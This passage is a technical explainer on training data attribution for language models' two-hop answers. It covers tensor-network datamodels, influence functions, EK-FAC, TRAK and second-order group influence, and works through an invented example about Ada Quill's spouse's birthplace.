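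The version with 60 documents needs four. A short formula can therefore involve many documents at once, and fitting a datamodel by searching for short formulas has a chance of finding it from a modest number of retrained models. The researchers call these tensor-network datamodels. They tested two main kinds. One adds up products as above, and the other, called a tensor train, links the documents in a chain.

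### An experiment with composed relations

To test the idea, Heidari and colleagues built a task that requires applying several relations in a row. The entities are the numbers 0 to 30, and each relation adds a fixed amount, starting again from 0 after 30. A question gives a starting number and three relations. For example, starting at 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3 gives 6, then 13, then 16.

The main version has 24 optional groups of training examples. Each question involves three relations. Every model learns one of them from shared background data, and three interchangeable optional groups teach each of the other two, so the ideal formula has degree 6. For each selection of groups, the researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch and measured the log-probability of the correct final number.

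There are about 16.8 million possible selections. The researchers fitted each datamodel to 512 or 1,024 of them and tested it on 256 others. They also used it to predict the effect of removing all three groups that teach a relation, which is the closest the experiment comes to deleting every copy of a premise.

| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 selections | Prediction error, 1,024 selections | Joint-removal error, 1,024 selections |
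|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.7 |
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.7 |
| Up to pairs of groups | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.1 |
| Kernel (predicts from similar selections) | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.1 |
| Tensor, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.9 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.4 |

A prediction error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The joint-removal error is measured in log-probability.

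Doubling the number of selections from 512 to 1,024 barely helped the linear datamodel, which is consistent with the problem being its linear form rather than a shortage of examples. Both tensor datamodels did better with 512 selections than any of the other methods did with 1,024.

With only 256 selections, the tensor train was no better than the linear datamodel at predicting joint removal. A third tensor design, which arranges the groups in a tree, was worse than the linear datamodel even with 1,024 selections, with a prediction error of 0.766. The tensor train works best when groups that teach the same relation sit next to each other in the chain, and the orders it could choose from included one based on the known relations. Someone searching for unknown premise documents would not have that information.

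#### Finding the groups that belong together

A second version of the task tests more directly whether a method finds every premise. It has 12 groups, and two groups teach each of the three relations. A triple is complete if it contains one group for each relation, so 8 of the 220 possible triples are complete for any one sequence of relations.

The researchers ranked all the triples by the interaction strength each datamodel predicted, and scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 if all the complete triples come first. After 160 new selections, the tensor train scored 0.762, compared with 0.318 for a datamodel with products of up to three groups and 0.055 for the linear one. A random ranking would score roughly 0.04. With 48 or 64 selections, the datamodel with products of up to three groups did slightly better than the tensor train.

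They also scored each group separately, which is the more usual approach. They took the three groups with the highest Shapley values and checked whether they covered all three relations, which is much like measuring both-premise recall with a cutoff of three. The top three groups covered all three relations 40% of the time with the tensor train's values, 60% with a combination of the linear and tensor-train datamodels, and never with leave-one-out. In this design, removing one group leaves the training data unchanged because another group supplies identical examples, so every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero.

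Even perfect Shapley values would not solve this. Six groups matter to each sequence, and in the ideal case each has a value of 1/6. Picking three of the six at random gives a complete triple 40% of the time (8 out of 20). Otherwise, two of the three cover the same relation and one relation is missing. Individual scores don't show which documents duplicate each other, so copies of one premise can fill the top ranks and leave out the other.

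The same problem affects how researchers evaluate attribution methods. A common measure, the linear datamodeling score, adds up the scores of the documents in each training set and checks whether the totals rank the retrained models correctly. Suppose two documents record Ada Quill's marriage and two give Tomas Verrin's birthplace. Each has a Shapley value of exactly 1/4, so any two add up to 1/2. The total is therefore the same for a model trained on one of each, which gets the answer right, and a model trained on the two marriage documents, which gets it wrong. Heidari and colleagues give this example in general form. They found the same effect in an eight-group version of their task, where the kernel datamodel's predictions had a correlation of 0.738 with the retraining results, compared with 0.386 for the totals of its Shapley values.

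#### Fine-tuning on documents

Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, Qwen2-7B, 96 times on different selections of documents about people's sports and music. The documents covered five associations between a sport and a kind of music. Each association had four documents for the sport and four for the music, which made ten groups that could be included or left out. Every run also included 80 background documents.

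On selections not used to train the datamodels, the linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variation in results (R²), and a single tensor datamodel explained 66.8%. Averaging several tensor datamodels raised this to 73.4%. A datamodel with all pairs of groups reached only 56.5%, although both it and the tensor datamodel identified four of the five expected sport–music pairs as the strongest. The single tensor datamodel's gain of 8.9 percentage points over the linear one is about as large as its typical variation between data splits (8.4 points). All the splits also reuse the same fine-tuned models, so this evidence is suggestive but weaker than that from the arithmetic task.

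#### What the arithmetic task leaves out

The arithmetic task differs from Ada Quill's question in several ways, and most of them make it easier:

- The model writes out the intermediate numbers, so it doesn't have to join the facts internally, the step at which Balesni and colleagues' models failed.
- Every training example is itself a chain of three relations. The model practises joining all the time and only has to apply the skill to new combinations.
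- A relation is a rule that the model learns from 372 examples. Document A is a single fact about a single person.
- Groups that teach the same relation contain identical examples. Paraphrases in natural language vary, and a model may learn more from some than from others.
- If no group teaches a relation, the researchers force the model to treat it as adding zero, so the answer is reliably wrong. A language model without document B might still guess "Lunmark".

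The experiment is good evidence that a datamodel can learn complementary and redundant effects when they exist. It provides little evidence about how often such effects arise when language models are trained on ordinary text.

### How many runs a test needs

Two models trained on identical data still differ because their starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random. A single retrained model may therefore give a different answer for reasons unrelated to the missing document.

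Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, measured how much the random seed matters for leave-one-out. They trained a small network to predict concrete strength, using 500 different seeds, and then retrained it with each seed after removing one of four training examples. They compared the results with predictions from a method that traces an example's effect through the whole training run. The correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out is noisy and that earlier researchers were wrong to dismiss it as something attribution methods cannot predict.

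Fixing the random seed does not remove the noise. Taking out one example can change which examples share a batch from then on, and small differences early in training can grow until the two runs have very different parameters.

The effect in a two-document test should be much larger than in the concrete experiment, since removing a premise ought to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how reliably the model answers when it is trained on both documents. The table gives rough run counts from the standard sample-size formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. It assumes the three models missing one or both premises are equally likely to guess the answer.

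| Correct with both documents | Correct otherwise | Runs per version to detect the effect of removing one document | Runs per version to detect the interaction | Total runs for all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 35% | 5% | 24 | 33 | 132 |
| 15% | 5% | 138 | 212 | 848 |

The top row underestimates the runs needed, because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. If the removal made no difference and three of six runs gave the right answer, all three would come from the same version one time in ten by chance. Ten runs per version would be safer. The middle row uses 35% because Llama 3.1 70B answered 35% of Kim and colleagues' two-hop questions correctly. Measuring the probability of "Lunmark" instead of counting right answers should reduce the number of runs needed, since each run then gives more information.

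Testing many questions at once takes much less compute. A researcher could randomly divide 693 invented chains into four sets of about 173. In the first run, one set keeps both premises, another loses document A, another loses document B and the last loses both. The sets rotate over the next three runs, so every chain goes through all four versions and each version gets 693 results. Filler documents should replace the missing ones, so that the amount of training and the number of births in each city stay the same. This design would reliably show whether models need both documents on average, but checking the ranking for one particular question would still require repeating the runs.

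### The cost of using retraining to search

Even a few extra training runs can take too much compute for large language models. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) call repeated retraining of such models computationally prohibitive. To have a comparison for their attribution method, they built 256 subsets of the training data for each of four models. These models are small by current standards, with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, and were trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

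Their method avoids retraining by learning small adjustments to a finished model that imitate the effect of training on each subset. But it assumes that the effects of individual documents add up, and its training objective rewards adjustments that fit this assumption. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail in some settings. It would fail for a pair like documents A and B, which are designed so that their interaction is as large as the effect itself.

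Fine-tuning takes less compute, as the 96 runs with Qwen2-7B show, but the number of combinations soon becomes a problem. Balesni and colleagues' corpus has 41,580 premise documents (693 chains, two facts per chain and 30 paraphrases of each). Testing every document would take 41,580 retrained models, and testing every pair would take about 864 million. Treating all the paraphrases of a fact as one unit leaves 1,386 units, but these still form about 960,000 pairs. Gradient-based estimates of joint effects avoid the retraining but are approximate. Retraining is practical for checking a pair already selected by a method that needs less compute, and four versions of the model are enough for that if the researcher repeats the training of each one enough times.

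## What influence functions and TRAK compute for a composed answer

Influence functions and TRAK avoid most of this retraining by using gradients from one trained model or a few. Each method scores every document separately, with no term for interactions between documents. A small calculation shows that documents A and B can still both score high, but in a real network one of them might score low for several reasons.

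### The influence formula

For Ada Quill's question, the influence function estimates how fast the log-probability of "Lunmark" would change as one document gained weight in training:

influence of a document on the answer = q · H⁻¹d

- q is the query gradient. It has one number per parameter, which gives how fast the log-probability of "Lunmark" rises as that parameter increases.
- d is the document gradient. It gives the same information for the text of the training document.
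- H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian. It describes how steeply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from the values that minimise it. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from the document into a movement of the parameters. The movement is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and small where many other documents hold the parameters in place.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score is high if the parameter change caused by the document raises the probability of the answer.

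The formula follows from the fact that the gradients of all the documents sum to zero at the minimum. Extra weight on one document makes the sum nonzero, and H⁻¹d is the direction in which the parameters have to move to bring it back to zero. For a corpus of N documents, multiplying the influence by 1/N estimates the effect of adding a second copy of the document, and multiplying by −1/N estimates the effect of removing it.

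A researcher can calculate q · H⁻¹ once per question and reuse it for every document. But searching the whole corpus still requires computing every document's gradient, which takes about as much computation as a pass through the training data.

### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature matrix

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries. EK-FAC makes it manageable in four steps:

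1. Replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters near their current values. Then add a small constant, called damping, along the diagonal. Unlike H, the result always has an inverse.
2. Ignore the connections between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
3. Assume that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The layer's matrix then splits into two factors, one for inputs and one for outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 4 million weights and a matrix with 16 trillion entries, but the two factors have only 17 million entries between them.
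4. Correct the scale. The factors supply a set of directions and an estimate of the curvature along each one. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature again from sampled gradients.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested these approximations on small networks that classify handwritten digits. More accurate matrices consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from leaving out the correction in step 4.

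Because of step 2, the total score is a sum of separate scores for each layer, so document A's score comes only from layers where its gradient overlaps with the query gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each word position separately. It left out the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. If training on document A mainly changed the attention layers, its score would be too low.

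### TRAK's steps

The linear classifier that Park and colleagues substitute for the network is a logistic regression. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure each output by its log-odds, f = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct output. Treat f as a linear function of the parameters. The network is now a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to a vector φ. Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. In one setting, Yu and colleagues shortened gradients of about 130 million entries to 4,000.
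3. Calculate φ(question) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(document) × (1 − p). Φ is a table with the φ of every document, and p is now the probability that the model gives to the document's own correct output.
4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the corpus.
5. Subtract a fixed amount from every positive score and set the scores below that amount to zero. Park and colleagues call this soft-thresholding, and treat negative scores in the same way.

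The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the curvature matrix. Its inverse gives rare directions more weight, much as BM25 does for rare words. Suppose thirty documents record births in Lunmark, and all raise the probability of "Lunmark" after "born in". The inverse divides this shared direction by about thirty, while a direction that only document A uses keeps its full size. This should help document A against the decoys.

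The averaging step could make both premises harder to find. If each model trains on a random half of the corpus and each premise appears in one document, only about a quarter of the models see both. The others cannot combine the facts, so their query gradients contain little information about combining them. With 30 paraphrases of each premise, almost every model would see both facts. Park and colleagues also allow averaging over several saved versions of one model, which avoids the problem if that model trained on the whole corpus.

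### When the answer is a product of two facts

The effect of composition on these scores is easiest to see in a model with two parameters. Let a be the strength of the first fact (Ada Quill's spouse is Tomas Verrin) and b the strength of the second (Tomas Verrin was born in Lunmark). Suppose that the logit of "Lunmark", its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, is

logit = a × b

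The logit is zero if either fact is missing. Let a = 3 and b = 1, and suppose each document adds 0.1 to the strength of its own fact.

The query gradient is the rate at which the logit rises with each parameter. That rate is b = 1 for the first fact and a = 3 for the second. The scores are therefore:

- Document A: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- Document B: 3 × 0.1 = 0.3
- A decoy that changes neither fact: 0

Both premises score above zero and above the decoy, so a first-order score, which uses only gradients, can find both documents even though neither is enough alone. The scores sum to 0.4, slightly less than the 0.41 by which adding both documents raises the logit (from 3 to 3.1 × 1.1 = 3.41), but this doesn't affect the ranking.

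The document that states the weaker fact scores higher because each fact's strength multiplies the effect of the other. If the corpus states the marriage often and the birthplace once, the marriage will usually be the stronger fact, and each document that states it will have a low score. These scores are still above zero, unlike the leave-one-out effects of repeated documents in the ideal case.

Documents other than the two premises can also score well. The model must be able to join facts, and it may learn this from two-hop examples about other people. Let c be the strength of that ability, so that logit = a × b × c, with c = 1. A document that adds 0.1 to c scores 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as document B and three times as much as document A. Many documents would contribute to c, so each might add much less than 0.1. But if one did rank above document A, its score would still be causally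 correct, because the answer does depend on the ability to join facts.

TRAK's approximations may not preserve such small differences. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, found that treating the model as linear and projecting the gradients can both cause large errors, so TRAK's ranking can differ a lot from the true one. TRAK still separates documents with much more influence from the rest. In the example, documents A and B could swap places, but both should stay above the decoys if 0.1 is large compared with the errors.

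This is less reassuring because the proofs assume more training examples than parameters, which is rarely true of language models. They also compare two extremes, a test example identical to a training example and one unrelated to the training data. Document A's relation to the question falls between these, since it supplies half of what the answer needs.

Soft-thresholding could also erase document A's score. With a threshold of 0.15, document B's score falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and document A's falls from 0.1 to 0, the same as the decoys' scores.

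### Why a premise may score low in a real network

In the product example, the answer depends on the same two parameters that the documents change. A real network may store a fact in a way that it does not use to answer the question, and its attribution scores also reflect words, document length and the model's confidence.

#### The question and the document may use different parameters

For the weights of a single layer, the gradient at each word is the product of two vectors: the input that the layer receives, and the direction in which its output should change. When a method compares two such gradients without a curvature correction, the overlap is

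(similarity of the inputs) × (similarity of the output changes)

Both factors have to be large, and wording affects the first. *Back Attention* (2025) points out that a language model reads from left to right, so its internal state at the first relation is the same whether or not a second relation follows. If document A said "Ada Quill's spouse is Tomas Verrin" and the question were "Ada Quill's spouse's birthplace is", the state at the first "spouse" would be identical in the document and the question. If the document said "is married to" instead, the states could be quite different.

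The second factor is a greater concern for document A. Training on it changes the output so that the next words are "Tomas Verrin", but answering the question requires an output that the model can use to look up a birthplace. If the model represents Tomas Verrin differently as an output and as an input, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, the two changes may have little in common. Document A's score would then be close to zero.

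A model that joined the facts must have bridged this gap, so the overlap cannot be zero in every layer. But the overlap might occur in only a few layers, and the other layers would add only noise to the total.

Document B can have a similar problem. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* distinguishes models that use one lookup function for both steps from models that use a separate function for each. A model with one function can use a fact in either step after learning it once, but a model with two has to learn Verrin's birthplace in the second function as well. If document B taught the birthplace only to the first function and another document taught it to the second, document B would score low even though it states the premise. Which case applies depends partly on which layers handle each step.

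*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* gives some evidence that wording matters this much. In its tests on ordinary language-model outputs, training texts had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. "Lunmark is the birthplace of Tomas Verrin" might therefore score very low, even though it states the same fact as document B. Document A might score even lower, because it contains no phrase from the completion. But the tests did not cover composed answers, so applying the result to document A is a guess.

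#### The answer word favours document B and its decoys

The query gradient covers everything that would make "Lunmark" more likely, including a general tendency to produce "Lunmark" after "born". Document B trains the model to produce this word, and so does the sentence "Mira Dalgaard was born in Lunmark". Because Document A does not, its whole score has to come from the marriage fact.

Suppose this general tendency gives a document a score of 0.2 in the product example. Document B scores 0.5, every document about a Lunmark birth scores 0.2, and document A still scores 0.1. With fifty such decoys, document A ranks 52nd. Both methods' corrections should reduce the 0.2, since so many documents share this direction, but perhaps not enough. When Yu and colleagues added decoys that copied the form of the question and ended in the correct answer, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero.

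#### Documents with large gradients can dominate

A document's score depends on both the length and the direction of its gradient. If document A has a gradient of length 1 and a similarity of 0.3 to the corrected query gradient, it scores 0.3. An unrelated document with a gradient of length 10 and a similarity of 0.05 scores 0.5. Such a document could rank near the top for almost any question, ahead of both premises.

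Dividing by the gradient's length would put document A first, but the result would no longer estimate the effect of removing a document. A document with a large gradient may really have had a large effect. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead divide the scores by the information content of the model's answer. This makes scores comparable across questions but cannot change the order of the documents for any one question.

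#### Confident predictions contribute little

Language models normally train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability p of the correct word. In terms of the log-odds f, this loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Its slope with respect to f is −(1 − p), so:

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model gives "Lunmark" a probability of 0.99 in document B, the word's loss gradient is only 1% the size of its log-odds gradient. For another word with a probability of 0.5, the figure is 50%, so an uninformative word can get fifty times as much weight as the word that states the fact. This matters for two-hop questions because a model must know both facts well to join them.

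An exact curvature matrix would largely cancel this factor. Take one parameter, the log-odds of a fact that only one document states. The gradient is 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p), so dividing one by the other gives 1/p, which is close to 1 for any well-known fact. Damping undoes much of this cancellation, and TRAK's matrix leaves out the p(1 − p) weighting altogether:

| Score of a document | Fact known with p = 0.99 | Fact known with p = 0.75 | Ratio |
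|---|---|---|---|
| Exact curvature | 1.01 | 1.33 | 1.3 |
| Curvature with damping of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 9.6 |
| TRAK's correction | 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 |

Park and colleagues omitted the weighting because it made little difference in their experiments. Yu and colleagues suggest using log-odds gradients for the training documents and dropping the factor 1 − p, which improved recall in their experiments.

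#### Which premise is more likely to be missing

How these effects combine depends on which fact the model knows better. If the corpus repeats the marriage and states the birthplace once, they all favour document B, because its fact is weaker, the model is less confident about that fact, and the document contains the answer word. Document A is then more likely to be missing from the top ranks.

If the corpus states the marriage once and repeats the birthplace, the product and the confidence factor favour document A, but the answer word still favours document B. The calculations do not show which document would rank higher. Varying the number of paraphrases would help separate the explanations. If document A's rank improved as the marriage became the weaker fact, that would fit the product example. If it stayed low throughout, the more likely cause would be a mismatch between the parameters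 that the document and the question use.

### What the method assumes

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that the change in the training data is small, and that the curvature matrix has an inverse. Large language models generally do not meet the first condition, because training them until the loss stops falling would take too much compute and could cause overfitting. The third usually fails too, because many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss has no curvature in some directions.

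Damping makes the calculation possible but changes what the result means. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes the damped score as an estimate of how the parameters would respond to a document if a penalty kept both the parameters and the model's outputs close to their current values. This response is more local than the effect of retraining without document A. The study checked EK-FAC against the local response, not against retraining, and warns that influence functions probably miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

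That warning applies directly to models that learn to join facts late in training, as in grokking. It may also apply to the direct link that Lin and colleagues describe, since a small change at the end of training does not reproduce the gradual process that formed the link.

The assumption of a small change is most doubtful when a fact has few sources. TRAK adapts the standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, which divides each score by a correction term, but Park and colleagues leave that term out. If n identical documents are the only source of a fact, the term is 1 − 1/n. Dividing by it raises the score by only 3% with 30 documents but doubles it with two. With one document, the term is zero and the formula gives no finite score. TRAK therefore underrates documents with few substitutes, whose removal matters most. Tong and colleagues analyse the version with the correction,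 so their conclusions may not carry over to the simplified version when a fact has few sources.

The scores can be useful even when the assumptions fail. Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a model with 7 billion parameters and retrained it. Its accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. This shows that the top-ranked documents matter as a group, but not that the ranking includes every document the model needed.

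### More accurate curvature, sampling and training paths

Several recent methods relax some of these assumptions. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use EK-FAC to speed up an iterative calculation that approaches the exact damped result after a few hundred steps. Its predictions correlated with retraining results at around 0.5 in many settings, and often at 0.6 when averaged over several models. For a convolutional image network, the correlation with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

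Wang and colleagues also found that directions with low curvature are essential for good estimates. A fact that appears in one document out of millions, as in the Ada Quill example, adds very little curvature, and damping shrinks the score most in low-curvature directions. More accurate calculation could therefore especially help with rare premises. But the correlations are linear datamodeling scores, so they do not measure whether both premises of a composed answer rank highly.

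Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate influence without inverting a matrix. They start from the trained model, make many small random changes to its parameters, and record the loss on the question and on each training document after each change. A document scores highly if its loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on the question. The method still works when the curvature matrix has no inverse, and it captures more of the loss's shape than the gradient and curvature at one point. In retraining experiments it matched the best influence functions. Errors can arise because the random changes may not sample the surrounding parameters evenly, and because the result depends on how far the changes can move the parameters from the trained model.

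For the product example, sampling gives the same answer as the influence formula. If a and b vary independently around 3 and 1 by the same amount, the covariance of a × b with b is three times its covariance with a, so document B again scores three times as high as document A. Sampling would help more with damping and curvature than with the imbalance between a strong fact and a weak one. Kreer and colleagues also offer a version that divides by the variability of each loss, giving a correlation between −1 and 1, so documents with highly variable losses don't dominate.

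Other methods follow the whole training run and do not assume that it reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that earlier versions wrongly assumed plain gradient descent. Most modern models use the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each parameter's updates. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between the scores and the measured effect of leaving an example out of one training step from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example, so the scores are least reliable for documents that the model saw early.

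Methods that follow the training run can also assign credit differently depending on the order of the documents. TracIn, a simpler method of this kind, adds up the overlap between the question's gradient and the document's gradient at several points in training. Suppose the model learns the marriage first, so a rises from 0 to 3 while b stays at 0. The logit also stays at 0, so document A gets no credit. When b later rises from 0 to 1, the logit rises to 3, and document B gets all the credit. If the model learned the birthplace first, document A would get all the credit. Shuffling the documents and repeating them over several passes should spread the credit more evenly, but a premise the model learned early and never saw again could still score close to zero.

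## Second-order group influence as a test for the pair

Influence functions and TRAK can rank documents A and B at the top without showing that the model combined their facts. Suppose one model calculates the logit of "Lunmark" as a × b, where a and b are the strengths of the two facts. Another calculates it as a + b, because each document makes "Lunmark" more likely by itself. At a = b = 1, increasing either parameter raises the logit at a rate of 1 in both models, so each document gets the same first-order score in both.

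If removing both documents sets both strengths to 0, the scores add up to a predicted drop of 2. This is correct for a + b, which falls from 2 to 0, but a × b falls only from 1 to 0. Summed scores therefore cannot distinguish documents that work together from documents that act separately.

Second-order group influence adds interaction terms to the sum of the documents' individual influences. Removing documents changes the model's parameters, which changes the answer, and interactions can arise at either step. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) refines the estimate of how the parameters change, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) refines the estimate of how the answer changes.

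### Refining the parameter shift

Let s be the first-order estimate of the parameter shift, which adds up the shifts from removing each document separately. It leaves out the removed documents' contribution to the curvature of the loss. Without them the loss curves less, so the parameters move further than s.

Basu and colleagues correct for this by expanding the new parameters in powers of the change in the documents' weight and keeping the squared terms. They drop the third derivatives of the loss, which are exactly zero for squared error. For a group that makes up a tiny part of the corpus, the formula is approximately:

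shift ≈ s + H⁻¹Cs

C is the part of the curvature matrix that comes from the removed documents. Multiplying s by C gives the resistance these documents offered to the movement, and H⁻¹ converts that resistance into extra movement. The method estimates the change in an answer by multiplying the shift by the answer's gradient, so it still treats the answer as a linear function of the parameters.

The correction matters most for documents that repeat each other. Suppose two identical documents state the marriage, and a first-order estimate says that removing each one shifts a by 1 unit. In linear regression the exact shift is also known, so we can compare all three:

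| Share of the curvature along a from each document | First-order shift | With the correction | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 2 | 3.6 | 10 |

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) calls this effect amplification and proves that removing several copies of an example from a linear regression always has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each copy alone. In the 40% case, removing both copies has six times the effect of removing one. The second-order correction captures most of the gap when other documents also support the fact, but little of it when the two copies are almost the only source.

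In the a × b model, document A contributes curvature only along a, and removing document B moves only b, so the second-order interaction between them is zero. The corrected estimate therefore includes an interaction between two paraphrases of the marriage, but none between the marriage and the birthplace.

### Expanding the answer

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order shift s and add the curvature of the target, the quantity whose change they want to estimate. With q for the target's gradient and T for its curvature matrix:

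change in target ≈ q · s + ½ s · Ts

For a group of two documents, s is the sum of the separate shifts s_A and s_B, so the estimate has five parts:

- the first-order scores, q · s_A and q · s_B
- each document's own second-order effect, ½ s_A · Ts_A and ½ s_B · Ts_B
- the pair term, s_A · Ts_B

Only the pair term involves both documents. It is large if removing document A shifts the parameters in a way that changes how much removing document B matters.

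For the a × b model with the logit as the target, the calculation at a = b = 1 is:

- q = (1, 1), s_A = (−1, 0) and s_B = (0, −1)
- T is 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it, because the logit curves only when a and b change together
- First-order scores: −1 − 1 = −2
- Each document's own second-order effect: 0
- Pair term: +1
- Total: −2 + 1 = −1

The total is exact because the logit falls from 1 to 0. The pair term is the interaction measured by retraining four models, with the opposite sign because drops count as negative here. For the a + b model, both T and the pair term are zero. This target therefore distinguishes the two models, which first-order scores could not do.

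#### Using the loss instead

Now let the target be the squared error, ½(1 − ab)². At a = b = 1 the answer is correct, so the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Both first-order scores are therefore 0, and they would not distinguish either premise from an irrelevant document.

All four entries of T are 1, so each document's own second-order effect is ½ and the pair term is +1. The estimated total is 2, but removing both documents raises the loss only from 0 to ½, the same as removing one. The real interaction is ½ − (½ + ½) = −½, so the pair term has the wrong sign and size. Near the minimum, the loss is approximately ½(change in a + change in b)², so removing both facts appears to double the error, but the error cannot grow once the logit has reached 0.

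The estimate is much more accurate for small changes. If a and b each fall by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.018 and the estimate is 0.02. Even then, the pair term shows only that both documents push the answer in the same direction, as they would in the a + b model.

For a language model, the usual target is the log-probability of the answer. Suppose that the only alternative to "Lunmark" has a fixed logit of 0, and let p be the probability of "Lunmark" and f its logit. The entry of T that connects a and b is then:

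(1 − p) × (1 − p × f)

This is positive when the model is unsure and becomes negative once p exceeds about 0.78. A test that looks for a positive pair term would therefore miss composition in the answers the model is most confident about. The logit avoids this problem, so it is the better target for finding premise pairs.

### Premise pairs and paraphrase pairs

A useful test should also distinguish a premise pair from two copies of the same premise. Suppose two documents state the marriage and two give the birthplace, and removing any one of them lowers the strength of its fact by ½. The table gives the pair term at a = b = 1 for two of these documents, computed with the exact curvature of each target and with two approximations used for large models.

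| Target | Pair | Exact curvature | Gauss–Newton | Layers kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Marriage and birthplace | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | Marriage twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability | Marriage and birthplace | +0.018 | −0.049 | 0 |
| Log-probability | Marriage twice | −0.049 | −0.049 | −0.049 |
| Squared error | Marriage and birthplace | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Squared error | Marriage twice | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

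With exact curvature, the logit and the log-probability distinguish the two kinds of pair, but squared error gives both the same value. The repeated marriage scores zero even though its copies interact, because their redundancy is in the parameter shift, which Heo and colleagues treat as linear. Basu's correction would capture this redundancy.

The pair term for the logit also helps identify decoys. The general tendency to answer "Lunmark" is a separate term added to a × b, and a decoy such as "Mira Dalgaard was born in Lunmark" affects only that tendency. Its pair term with either premise is therefore zero, even if its first-order score is higher than document A's.

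However, a positive pair term does not prove that both documents are premises. If the logit is a × b × c, where c is the ability to join facts, then a two-hop example about other people that strengthens c has a positive pair term with A and with B.

Heo and colleagues interpret the pair term mainly as a measure of overlap. For logistic regression with the loss as the target, they prove that the pair term of two similar examples is positive if their labels agree and negative if they differ. In their image experiments, the pairs with the most negative terms were similar-looking images from different classes. Two-hop answering involves a different kind of cooperation, because documents A and B need not be similar.

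### What the approximations leave out

The Gauss–Newton column shows that a common approximation can remove the evidence of composition. When a target is a function of the logit, its curvature matrix has two parts. The first comes from the curvature of that function and depends on the documents' first-order effects on the logit. The second comes from the curvature of the logit itself. Gauss–Newton keeps only the first part, but the interaction between a and b in a × b is in the second.

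When the target is the logit, the Gauss–Newton approximation sets the whole matrix T to zero, and the estimate for removing both premises returns to −2. When the target is the log-probability, the approximation gives premise pairs and paraphrase pairs the same negative value. For squared error at a perfect answer, it equals the exact curvature, which does not reflect composition either.

Heo and colleagues use Gauss–Newton to approximate the training loss's curvature matrix, which they have to invert. In their tests on small models, they multiply by the target's curvature directly instead of using Gauss–Newton, but they treat that matrix as block-diagonal, which normally means ignoring interactions between layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, they calculate the products in a small projected space and do not specify how they approximate the target's curvature. An estimate built only from gradients would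 lose the same information that Gauss–Newton does.

Ignoring connections between layers is a serious problem for two-hop questions. If a model looks up the spouse in an early layer and the birthplace in a later one, the entry of T that links a and b connects two layers, so the approximation sets it to zero. A researcher testing for premise pairs should use products with the full, exact curvature of the logit, which take a few times as much computation as a gradient and don't require an inverse.

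Even exact curvature would miss some cases. Suppose the model answers using a single weight that links Ada Quill directly to Lunmark and adds to the logit. The logit is linear in that weight, so the pair term is zero, even though the link would not have formed without both documents. The interaction happened during training and is no longer visible in the final model.

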